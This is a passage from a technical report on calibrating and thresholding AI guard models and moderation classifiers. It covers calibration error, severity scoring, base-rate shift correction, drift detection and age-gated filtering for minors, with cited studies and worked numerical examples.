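Two studies from 2026 report lower averages, but they use different benchmarks, so their figures cannot be compared directly with those from 2024. Hu found an average ECE of 13% for four guard models on benchmarks outside their training data, against 20.5% for general-purpose language models. The four included Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which Liu and colleagues had also tested. Lek and colleagues built a guard model, LLaDA-Guard, that compares how likely the text would be if it were unsafe with how likely it would be if it were safe. Its average ECE was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Converting the two likelihoods into a probability of harm requires a base rate, and Lek and colleagues assume that half of all messages are harmful, which is far too high for most services.

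A low ECE is not enough for a deployer with a low threshold. With the usual ten bins, every score below 0.1 falls in the same bin as every score above 0.9, because both count as at least 90% confidence. The thresholds for adults and minors in the running example, 4.8% and 0.2%, both fall in that bin. A guard model could therefore have a very low ECE and still not distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 5% one.

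The average can also hide opposite errors. Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged most harmless content, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall ECE of the five models Hu ranked but missed more than half of the harmful items. Scores can be well calibrated overall but wrong for a particular dialect or group. A deployer learns more by labeling messages that score near the threshold and counting how many are harmful.

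### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling divides the difference $d$ by a single number $T$ before converting it to a probability. Platt scaling multiplies it by one number and adds another:

$$p_{\text{temp}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}},\qquad p_{\text{Platt}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ad+b)}}$$

The deployer chooses $T$, or $a$ and $b$, to make the labels in a set of examples as probable as possible. A temperature above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5. With $T=3$, a raw score of 1% becomes 18%, so a message moves from well below the adult assistant's threshold of 4.8% to well above it. Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, so correcting a model that scores everything too high requires Platt scaling, where $b$ shifts all the scores in the same direction.

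How well temperature scaling works seems to depend on where the examples come from. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the benchmark items and tested it on the other half, which reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9, so all the models had been badly overconfident. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to the others. No guard model's average ECE improved by more than about 3 points, and a few got worse. The two studies tested different models, which may explain part of the difference in results, but a temperature fitted on someone else's messages is a risky substitute for one fitted on local messages.

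Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It runs the guard model on an empty input, such as a space, and corrects for any bias toward one verdict. This slightly lowered ECE on prompts for most of the guard models, but it raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

Rescaling with a positive multiplier leaves the order of the messages unchanged. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found that this kind of rescaling does little to help classifiers choose which cases to decline when unsure. It also gives a deployer no new operating points, because each one was already available at some threshold on the raw score. A deployer therefore needs calibration to calculate a threshold from the relative seriousness of each type of error, but not to choose the best threshold from measured error rates.

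Neither approach helps much if nearly all the scores are the same. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two guard models for text and images. ResponseGuard gives a score immediately, and a single temperature reduced its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. The other model writes out its reasoning first, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. It has usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the final word carries almost no information about its uncertainty. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its catch rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also reports that reasoning can improve accuracy while reducing the catch rate at low false-positive rates. A deployer who needs a low false-positive rate should check the spread of scores before choosing a reasoning model.

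### Probability and severity

Some guard models score how severe a message is, not how likely it is to break a rule. A single number can't represent both. Suppose the scale runs from 0 for innocent messages to 100 for attempts to groom a child, with mild insults at 20. A message that is certainly a mild insult scores 20. If the model averages over the possibilities, a message with a 20% chance of being a grooming attempt and an 80% chance of being innocent also scores 20. Because the scores are the same, no threshold can allow the insult and block the possible grooming attempt.

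The cost rule handles such cases if the deployer knows the probability of each level of severity. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a message belongs to level $k$, and let $v_k$ be the net benefit of flagging a message at that level, which is negative when flagging does more harm than good. The system should flag the message when

$$\sum_k p_k v_k>0$$

Suppose flagging an innocent message has a value of −1, flagging a mild insult −0.5 and flagging a grooming attempt +500. Flagging the insult has a negative value, so the system leaves it alone. A message with a 20% chance of being a grooming attempt and an 80% chance of being innocent is different. Flagging it has an expected value of 0.2 × 500 − 0.8 × 1, or about 99, so the system flags it.

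*FlexGuard*, published in February 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to build a severity score that deployers can adjust. Its benchmark, FlexBench, contains 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 prompts paired with responses. Annotators placed each item in one of five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. The benchmark defines three levels of strictness. The strict level accepts only benign items, the moderate level also accepts the low tier, and the loose level accepts the benign, low and moderate tiers.

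The researchers trained FlexGuard on severity scores from another language model, which followed a written rubric with a 20-point band for each tier. They rescaled those scores to fit the training data's safe or unsafe labels, using the range 0–40 for safe items and 40–100 for unsafe ones. A score of 70 from the first model became 28 if the item was labeled safe and 82 if it was labeled unsafe. FlexGuard then learned to reproduce the adjusted scores, first from worked examples and then through reinforcement learning, with a larger reward the closer it came. A FlexGuard score of 70 places a message in the high tier and does not mean that it has a 70% chance of being harmful, although the paper calls the score "calibrated".

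The table gives F1 scores for prompts. The last row is what a system would get by flagging every message.

| | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items that count as harmful | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| FlexGuard, fixed thresholds (20, 40, 60) | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, tuned thresholds | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5, given the rules in writing | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
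| Llama Guard 3 8B, tuned thresholds | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard's F1 drops by 19.2% from strict to loose, which the paper presents as evidence that guard models trained on two labels perform poorly when strictness changes. Part of the drop probably comes from the test's mix of items. Half of the items are benign and the other tiers are equally common, so the share that counts as harmful falls from 50% under "strict" to 25% under "loose", which lowers F1. If a classifier had a catch rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 20% at both levels, its F1 would fall from 83 to 69, almost the same drop as Qwen3Guard's.

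Comparing models at the same level of strictness avoids this problem. FlexGuard is only 1 point ahead of Qwen3Guard under "strict" but 11 points ahead under "loose", where the task is to separate serious content from milder violations. Training on severity seems to help with that task. On public benchmarks that label prompts only as safe or unsafe, FlexGuard has the same average as Qwen3Guard in its more permissive mode.

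The tuned thresholds are those with the best F1 on a separate validation set, so they don't account for how much each kind of error matters or how common harmful messages are in practice. Llama Guard 3's result on prompts under "strict" is exactly what flagging everything would give, so its tuned threshold probably let nothing through. F1 rewards flagging everything when half of the messages are harmful, but no real service could use such a setting. A deployer can still use FlexGuard's scores to rank messages by severity, but needs to choose new thresholds.

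### What vendors' strictness settings control

Microsoft's severity grades and Google's blocking levels give deployers a few fixed settings to choose from. Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe, and lets deployers choose between a strict mode that treats controversial content as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it as safe.

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the label "controversial" is closer to a sign of disagreement between models than a middle level of severity. The developers trained pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, so that one of each pair was stricter than the other. When the two gave different verdicts on a training example, the developers labeled it controversial. Loose mode allows controversial content and blocks unsafe content, so an adult service using it could let through a grave but ambiguous message and block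 a mild but clear violation.

Which mode does better depends on the set of prompts. The 8B model had a higher F1 in loose mode on ToxicChat (82.8, versus 68.9 in strict mode) and in strict mode on Aegis (91.4, versus 76.0 in loose mode). The report's average of 90.0 across seven English benchmarks uses the better mode for each. A deployer has to pick one mode in advance, and the average for either mode alone is about 86.

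A guard model that takes a written policy as input, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, lets the deployer describe how strict it should be. That gives the deployer more control over what counts as a violation, but not necessarily over the error rates. On FlexBench, GPT-5 received separate written rules for each strictness level, and its F1 on prompts still varied by more than 8% between its best and worst levels. If a guard model returns only a verdict, each version of the policy has a single operating point, which the deployer has to measure again after changing the wording.

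### Measuring an operating point

To estimate the catch rate, a deployer needs harmful messages with reliable labels. If the measured catch rate is $c$ and the sample contains $n$ harmful messages, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

With 200 harmful messages and a catch rate of 85%, the margin of error is 5 percentage points. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample would need 200,000 messages to contain that many harmful ones. The false-positive rate is much easier to measure, since 10,000 harmless messages give a margin of about 0.2 points at a rate of 1%. When harm is rare, the deployer hardly needs labels to estimate this rate, because nearly every flag is a false positive and the share of all messages flagged is therefore close to it. In the running example, MIDDLE flags 1.08% of all messages, and its true false-positive rate is 1%.

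Stratified sampling reduces the amount of labeling needed. The deployer divides messages into groups by score, labels a larger share of the high-scoring groups, and weights each result by the number of messages it represents. The 200,000 messages in the running example would split as follows.

| Group | Messages | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by MIDDLE | 2,168 | 170 |
| Flagged by STRICT but not by MIDDLE | 8,012 | 20 |
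| Flagged by neither | 189,820 | 10 |

Labeling the first two groups takes about 10,000 labels and finds 190 of the 200 harmful messages. The last group is harder to measure because a random sample of 5,000 messages from it would most likely contain no harmful ones. When a sample of $n$ messages contains none, the true share could still be as high as about $3/n$, which here means up to 114 undetected harmful messages. MIDDLE's catch rate could then be anywhere from 56% to 89%.

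To choose between two thresholds, a deployer only needs labels for the extra messages that the stricter one flags, so that it can compare the share that are harmful with the cost-based threshold. It doesn't need to know the catch rate of either setting. For the adult assistant's choice between LENIENT and MIDDLE, the harmful share was 2.7% and the cost-based threshold was 4.8%, and about 250 labels are usually enough to tell them apart.

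Closer decisions need far more labels. For minors, the choice between MIDDLE and STRICT depended on the difference between 0.25% and 0.2%, which would take nearly 40,000 labels to detect. The stakes are also lower, though, because wrongly choosing MIDDLE raises the total loss from errors by only 13%. Labeling mistakes matter more at such low rates. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless message in a hundred as harmful, the measured share will be about 1.25%, five times the true figure, and STRICT will look better than it is. Checking every message marked harmful a second time removes most of this error with little extra work.

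Using harmful examples from a public benchmark avoids having to search for them in the service's own messages, but the result then applies to the benchmark's messages. Those on a homework service, for example, may be shorter, more ambiguous or in another language. User reports come from the service itself, but they miss harm that nobody reported, and a private conversation with a chatbot has no bystanders to report it.

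### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold that limits the average rate of misses, whatever the classifier and however badly calibrated its scores. The deployer takes $n$ labeled harmful messages and picks the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{misses}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable miss rate. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the system misses the next harmful message. With 200 examples and a limit of 15%, the threshold may miss at most 29 of them. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 examples, and with exactly 19 the threshold has to catch them all.

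The guarantee is an average over the sets of examples that the deployer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold that misses more than 15%. It also does not limit false positives, which could be numerous enough to make the service unusable. Most importantly, the next harmful message must come from the same source as the examples, a condition called exchangeability. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), a study of changes in incoming messages, notes that the guarantees of a closely related method weaken when this condition fails. It can fail, for example, when people rewrite a message until it passes the filter. A change in how common harm is does not by itself break the guarantee, because the method uses only harmful examples.

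### Detecting a change in the messages

Even a carefully measured operating point becomes outdated when users start to write about different things or in different ways. Leong tested an alarm that looks for this without any labels. It stores a sample of scores from normal operation and compares it with the latest 100 or 200 scores. The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

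$$D=\max_x\,\big|F_{\text{recent}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)\big|$$

To set the alarm level, Leong ran the detector on 50 streams of harmless messages, recorded the largest gap in each, and took the 97th percentile.

In 86.8% of 800 test runs with four classifiers, the alarm went off after the change and stayed quiet on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 messages on average to detect the change. The rate of false alarms on unchanged streams of 500 messages was between 2% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier. At those rates, a service with 100,000 messages a day would have between 4 and 19 false alarms daily. For one classifier, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless messages came from a mixture of sources, including code and creative writing. Leong recommends setting the alarm level on representative traffic.

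The test was also easier than most real cases. The streams switched abruptly from harmless messages to mostly harmful ones, so the alarm was detecting a large change in the scores, not a loss of accuracy. When Leong mixed in harmful messages at a steady rate, the alarm caught the change 80% of the time only if at least 20% of the traffic was harmful. On a service with a base rate of 0.1%, that would be a 200-fold increase. In simulations, a method that adds up small deviations over time (CUSUM) detected a 4% share after about 930 messages, which is still 40 times the base rate. Such alarms are useful for noticing a sudden attack or a new group of users, but they can't replace regular labeling.

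### When the vendor changes the model

Scores can also change while the messages stay the same. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored the toxicity of text since 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on an older version. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts, with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. A website that kept the same threshold could have started letting through many comments it used to stop.

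Perspective's scores were also hard to interpret even before any update. Jigsaw normalized them on a dataset that was half toxic, so they do not match the share of toxic messages on any ordinary service. According to Hartmann and colleagues, they also do not correspond to severity or to the level of agreement among annotators. The model scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the documentation did not mention, so an insult after that point had no effect. Some users also tried to detect things that Perspective was not built for. When researchers used it to find incivility in tweets by members of Congress, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33.

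A deployer can detect unannounced model updates by saving a few hundred messages with their scores and rescoring them every day. If those scores change, the vendor has changed the model, and the deployer needs a new threshold at once. If they stay the same while the scores of new messages drift, the messages have changed, and the deployer needs to label a new sample to see whether the error rates have changed too.

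Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A Perspective threshold of 0.7 has no particular meaning on another classifier. Until Perspective closes, a service can score the same recent messages with both classifiers, find the threshold on the new one that flags the same share, and then label a sample of the messages on which the two disagree. After that, it will have only the Perspective scores it saved, or those Hartmann and colleagues have released for 5.9 million texts from 77 research datasets, which may differ greatly from its own messages.

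## When harm is more or less common than in the test data

A vendor's precision figure applies only where harm is as common as it was in the vendor's test data. The table shows how results for 100,000 messages change with the base rate at MIDDLE, the setting that catches 85% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Base rate | Harmful, caught | Harmless, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
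| 0.01% | about 9 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 85 | 999 | 7.8% |
| 1% | 850 | 990 | 46.2% |
| 5% | 4,250 | 950 | 81.7% |
| 50% | 42,500 | 500 | 98.8% |

The ratio of correct flags to false ones is

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false flags}}=\frac{\text{catch rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. If harm becomes ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall to about a tenth to keep precision where it was. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defense that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. When 1% of interactions are attacks, its precision is 47.6%. When 0.1% are, a defense needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% to do about as well.

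The last row matters because researchers often make half of a benchmark's items harmful, so that a model can't score well by giving every item the same answer. Hu did this in *Safety-Flag*. GPT-4.1 mini's error rates on that benchmark imply a precision of about 93%, but the same error rates would give a precision of 1.3% if 0.1% of items were harmful.

The effect also appears in real conversations. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. A language model screened conversations for suicide risk and self-harm. In a random sample of 600, clinicians found six with such content. The model had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, so its precision was 55%. On a test set that was half harmful, the same error rates would have given a precision of 99%. Six cases are too few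 to establish the catch rate, which could be as low as 54%.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

When only the base rate changes, a deployer can correct the scores without retraining anything. Elkan proved the theorem behind this in the same paper as the cost rule. It covers base-rate shift, in which harm becomes more or less common while harmful and harmless messages each look as they did before. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a message $x$ is harmful:

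$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{harmful})}{P(x\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor on the right compares how often a message like this turns up among harmful messages and among harmless ones. Under base-rate shift it stays the same. Dividing the equation for the new service by the equation for the test data therefore cancels it:

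$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\text{new base-rate odds}}{\text{old base-rate odds}}$$

Suppose a vendor calibrated a guard model on data that was half harmful, so the base-rate odds were 1, and a message scores 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. On an adult assistant with a base rate of 0.1%, the base-rate odds are 1/999, so the message's odds become 19/999, a 1.9% probability of harm. That is below the cost-based threshold of 4.8%, so the system should leave the message alone. On a counseling service with a base rate of 5%, the base-rate odds are 1/19. The same message then has a 50% probability of harm, and the system should show the helpline prompt.

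The threshold on the corrected probability depends only on costs, so it is 4.8% in both places. The equivalent cut-off on the raw score differs between them. For a model calibrated on data in which half the items are harmful, it is $1/(1+w)$, where $w$ is again the cost ratio multiplied by the local odds of harm.

| Case | Threshold on corrected probability | Cut-off on raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Adult assistant | 4.8% | 0.980 |
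| Minors | 0.2% | 0.666 |
| Counseling, helpline prompt | 4.8% | 0.487 |
| Counseling, refusal | 66.7% | 0.974 |
| Coursework | 4.8% | 0.998 |

A deployer who copied the helpline prompt's cut-off of 0.487 to the adult assistant would flag far too much.

The correction adds a constant to the difference between the model's two logits, as the second number in Platt scaling does. Going from a base rate of 50% to 0.1% subtracts 6.9 from that difference. A deployer who fitted Platt scaling to a random sample of local messages has already accounted for the local base rate, so applying the correction too would count it twice.

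### Estimating the base rate without labels

The correction requires the local base rate, which a new service seldom knows. If the classifier's error rates carry over, the deployer can work it out from the share of messages flagged. That share is the catch rate times $\pi$ plus the false-positive rate times $1-\pi$, so

$$\pi=\frac{\text{flag rate}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{catch rate}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

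If MIDDLE flags 5.2% of messages, the base rate is (5.2 − 1)/(85 − 1), or 5%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In the paper's simulations, the estimator stayed unbiased when the base rate differed between the labeled and unlabeled data, but the alternative corrections were biased. One of those alternatives assumes that precision is the same in both datasets, which is the mistake described at the start of this section.

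The formula works much better where harm is common. If the deployer has measured MIDDLE's false-positive rate as 1%, give or take 0.2 points, a flag rate of 5.2% implies a base rate between 4.8% and 5.2%. But on a service where 0.1% of messages are harmful, MIDDLE flags 1.08%, which is so close to its false-positive rate that the estimate could be anywhere from −0.1% to 0.3%. LENIENT has a lower false-positive rate, which narrows the range to between zero and 0.2% for the same 10,000 labels. It is therefore the better setting for estimating the base rate, even if the service uses another setting to decide which messages to act on.

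When harm is this rare, estimating the base rate from a random sample often takes fewer labels. A deployer who used MIDDLE's flags to estimate a base rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points would need more than 200,000 labeled harmless messages to measure the false-positive rate. Labeling about 15,000 random messages would give the same precision. Lee and colleagues conclude more generally that the corrected estimate beats direct labeling only when the classifier is accurate and the rate is not too close to 0 or 1.

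Ash's audit shows how uncertain the estimate can be. In December 2025, the screening model flagged 224 of 10,000 conversations. Given the error rates from the sample of 600, that implies 1.4% contained suicide risk or self-harm. But the sample is compatible with false-positive rates from 0.3% to 1.9%, and the estimate falls from 1.9% to 0.3% as that rate rises.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the idea to any number of categories and call it black-box shift estimation. The deployer builds a confusion matrix $C$ from labeled data, in which each column gives the shares of one true category that the classifier assigns to every category. If $\mathbf{f}$ lists how often the classifier chooses each category on the new service, the base rates are

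$$\boldsymbol{\pi}=C^{-1}\mathbf{f}$$

With two categories, this is the formula above. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the method uses only the classifier's decisions. It requires that each category look the same on the new service as in the labeled data, that the labeled data include every category found on the new service, and that the classifier can tell the categories apart. If the classifier often confuses hate with harassment, small errors in the matrix become large errors in the estimated base rates of both.

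The method can also give impossible answers, such as negative base rates, which Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) found common in practice in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*. In their example, a classifier is right 80% of the time on both classes and puts every new item in the first class. The formula then gives a base rate of 133% for that class and −33% for the other. They propose considering only base rates between 0% and 100% and choosing the one that best explains the counts. With two classes, this replaces a negative result with zero, which still leaves the deployer without a usable estimate.

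*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) traces the instability to matrices built from at most a few hundred examples per category. Kimura's estimator produces a range of plausible base rates and lets similar categories share information, which helps most with the rare ones. Knowing that the base rate is between 0% and 0.3% is more useful to a deployer than a single figure of 0.1%.

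### Using the scores as well as the flags

Counting flags discards the difference between a score of 0.51 and one of 0.99. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues published a maximum-likelihood method that uses the scores themselves. It starts from the base rate in the test data, corrects every score with Elkan's theorem, and takes the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate of the base rate. It then repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate stops changing.

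Suppose the model is calibrated on data in which half the messages are harmful, and on the new service 80% of messages score 0.1 and 20% score 0.9. The average score is 26%. Correcting the scores for a base rate of 26% lowers the average to 18%. Correcting the original scores again, with 18% as the base rate, gives 15%, and further rounds converge on 12.5%.

The method fails when the scores are not true probabilities. If the model were overconfident and gave those same messages 0.01 and 0.99, the method would settle at 19%, because it would count almost every high-scoring message as harmful.

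In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) show that temperature scaling is not enough to prevent such errors, because the average score can still differ from the true rate. They add a bias term for each class, which in the two-class case is Platt scaling. They also use the average calibrated score on the validation data as the starting rate, rather than the share labeled harmful, because otherwise the method can estimate a shift when nothing has changed.

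With these changes, maximum likelihood generally did better than black-box shift estimation in their tests. Sipka and colleagues' constrained form of the confusion-matrix method later did better still in most of their comparisons. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports a new estimator that consistently beats maximum likelihood on two standard image datasets, under several kinds of calibration. Most of these experiments used images, and the researchers changed the class proportions themselves, which kept the examples within each class similar before and after the change. The results are good evidence about which estimator to choose when each class stays the same, but a moderation team would still need to check whether that is true of its own content.

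### When harmless messages look different

Base-rate shift is a less natural assumption for moderation than for disease, because a new audience usually writes differently, while a disease produces much the same symptoms during an outbreak as before it. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labeled four sets of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave several models the network's full policy. They report precision and catch rates, from which GPT-5.6's false-positive rates can be calculated.

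| Set of posts | Share unsafe | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From verified organizations | 0% | – | 0% |
| Random | 2.7% | 58% | about 4% |
| Unlabeled, but similar to posts Bluesky had labeled | 34.6% | 86% | about 18% |
| Already labeled by Bluesky | 83.7% | 98% | about 75% |

Bluesky's own system had labeled the harmless posts in the last row by mistake, so they resembled violations, and GPT-5.6 flagged most of them too. Its precision rose from 31% on random posts to 87% on labeled ones. If the base rate alone had changed, precision would have risen to about 99%.

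A similar change appears in tests of crisis detection. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) used two datasets to test a filter made by Verily, the health company most of them work for. The harmless messages in Verily's own dataset were about topics such as appointments, insurance and lab results. In the other dataset, all the messages were related to mental health, including the harmless ones.

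| | False-positive rate, Verily data | False-positive rate, second dataset | Catch rate, Verily data | Catch rate, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 0.8% | 14.1% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0.1% | 10.1% | 41.9% | 88.2% |
| NVIDIA's guard model | 24.4% | 11.4% | 75.9% | 90.7% |

Nelson and colleagues project a precision of 72% for Verily's filter where 2% of messages are crises, using its false-positive rate on the first dataset. With its higher rate on the second dataset, precision would be 12%. NVIDIA's false-positive rate was lower on the second dataset, perhaps because that dataset included messages from NVIDIA's training data. Because the two rates changed in opposite directions, deployers have no standard adjustment to apply.

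The problem differs across the three settings in this report. Teenagers exaggerate, for example by writing that an exam killed them, which can raise the false-positive rate. They may also use slang such as "unalive" for suicide, which can lower the catch rate. Counseling clients talk about self-harm that is long past, and *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) lists such disclosures, along with metaphor and hyperbole, among the false positives that its second, slower check has to remove. One Ash user had made up a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm, and the safety classifier did not trigger when the user later wrote only in that code.

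An essay on genocide quotes and describes what it condemns. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) discusses this distinction between using harmful words and mentioning them, which earlier work had identified as a source of false positives. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services also flag too many reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech.

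Correcting for the base rate can make matters worse in these cases. Suppose a history course has a true base rate of 0.01%, and its essays raise MIDDLE's false-positive rate from 1% to 5.2%. MIDDLE then flags 5.2% of messages, and the formula gives a base rate of 5%, about 500 times too high. Based on that estimate, the deployer would lower the raw cut-off from 0.998 to 0.49 and block many more essays.

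*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) analyzes the same error in grading. When a deployer borrows error rates from another population, the resulting bias is inversely proportional to the catch rate minus the false-positive rate, so the bias is largest for weak classifiers. In one test, the same grader had a difference between these rates of 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on another's. In simulations where this difference was much larger for one model than for the other, comparing the two models with borrowed rates was less accurate than using the raw grades.

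### Telling the two changes apart

The flag rate at one setting can't distinguish the history course from a counseling service where 5% of messages are harmful and the false-positive rate is still 1%, because MIDDLE flags 5.2% in both. But if only the base rate has changed, every setting should give the same estimate of it. Suppose the essays also raise STRICT's false-positive rate from 5% to 12% and LENIENT's from 0.1% to 0.5%.

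| Setting | Counseling: flag rate | Counseling: estimated base rate | History course: flag rate | History course: estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRICT | 9.5% | 5% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| MIDDLE | 5.2% | 5% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| LENIENT | 3.1% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The history course's estimates differ by a factor of eleven, far more than sampling error would explain on a large service. Lipton and colleagues describe a more general version of this check, in which the deployer reweights the labeled test messages to match the estimated base rate and compares them with the new messages. If the assumption holds, the two samples should differ only by chance.

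Agreement between the settings doesn't prove that the assumption holds. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, if the data can change in any way, two populations can look identical without labels and still need different thresholds. If harmless essays received the same spread of scores as real threats, no analysis of the scores would reveal the problem.

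Reading some of the flagged messages is a quick and more reliable check. If the base rate in the example really had risen to 5%, about 16 of 20 flagged messages would be harmful. In the history course, only about one flagged message in 600 is harmful, so all 20 would almost certainly be harmless. The wrongly flagged messages are also likely to have something in common, such as an assignment or a phrase. *Lost in Moderation* grouped false positives by their words and found that names of religions and minorities stood out.

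Once the sample shows that the messages have changed, the deployer has to measure the operating point again on local data, using the sampling methods described earlier. The false-positive rate has often changed most. When the cost formula uses the new false-positive rates and the old catch rates, all three settings do more harm in the history course than having no filter.

The base-rate correction is still useful within a single service, where the same people write about similar things from week to week. If reports of self-harm rise after a celebrity's suicide, a deployer can update the base rate immediately, as long as a sample of the new flags is about as accurate as the formula predicts.

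## Minors: an age check followed by a content filter

When adults and teenagers use the same service, each message passes through two classifiers, the age gate and then the content filter. The filter's own error rates understate how much harmful content reaches minors, because the gate wrongly gives some minors the adult setting.

Suppose the service from the running example gives minors STRICT, which misses 5% of harmful messages, and adults LENIENT, which misses 40%. If the gate takes 12% of minors for adults, the miss rate for all minors is

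$$0.88\times 5\%+0.12\times 40\%=4.4\%+4.8\%=9.2\%$$

More than half of the misses come from the 12% of minors who are misrouted, assuming they encounter as much harmful material as other minors do. Even if STRICT, the teen setting, missed nothing, the overall miss rate would still be 4.8%. Halving the age check's error rate would lower the overall miss rate to 7.1%, about the same gain as halving STRICT's misses.

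The service could also tighten the adult setting, since some minors will get it anyway. If everyone the gate classes as an adult gets MIDDLE, the miss rate for minors falls to 6.2%. But this would mean more false positives for adults, who far outnumber minors. If a tenth of users are minors and the gate misses 12% of them, minors make up only 1.3% of the people on the adult setting. With the earlier cost ratios of 500 for minors and 20 for adults, MIDDLE becomes the better adult setting only when that share reaches 3.3%, which would require the gate to miss about 31% of minors.

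### How sure the gate should be

The gate needs a threshold too, and the earlier cost table supplies one if a false positive does as much harm to an adult as to a minor. Per 100,000 messages, giving a minor LENIENT instead of STRICT raises the cost of errors from 7,495 to 20,100, a loss of 12,605. Giving an adult STRICT instead of LENIENT raises it from 900 to 5,095, a loss of 4,195. The gate should therefore choose the teen setting when the probability that the user is a minor reaches

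$$\frac{4{,}195}{4{,}195+12{,}605}\approx 25\%$$

On these numbers, a service that is unsure of a user's age should treat the user as a minor. The case is stronger if adults can correct the mistake by proving their age. If that halves the loss to adults mistaken for minors, the threshold for treating a user as a minor drops to a 14% chance that they are one. Minors mistaken for adults have less reason to complain than adults mistaken for minors.

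A hard gate of this kind treats a user who is 30% likely to be a minor the same as one who is 99% likely. The alternative is to weight the two cost ratios by the probability $q$ that the user is a minor:

$$r=500q+20(1-q)$$

At a probability of 30%, the blended ratio is 164. The weighted error total per 100,000 messages is then 6,660 with LENIENT, 3,459 with MIDDLE and 5,815 with STRICT, so MIDDLE is best, although the hard gate would have applied STRICT. MIDDLE is the best of the three at any probability between 3.3% and 79%.

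Blending minimizes the average loss over everyone who looks 30% likely to be a minor, and most of them are adults. The thirteen-year-olds in that group get three times as many misses as they would with STRICT, and their parents may not accept the lower average as a justification. Blending also works only for thresholds. A rule on whether a chatbot takes part in romantic role-play still needs a yes-or-no decision about the user's age. A service can use both methods, with a hard gate for such rules and a sliding threshold for the filter.

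### How ChatGPT estimates age

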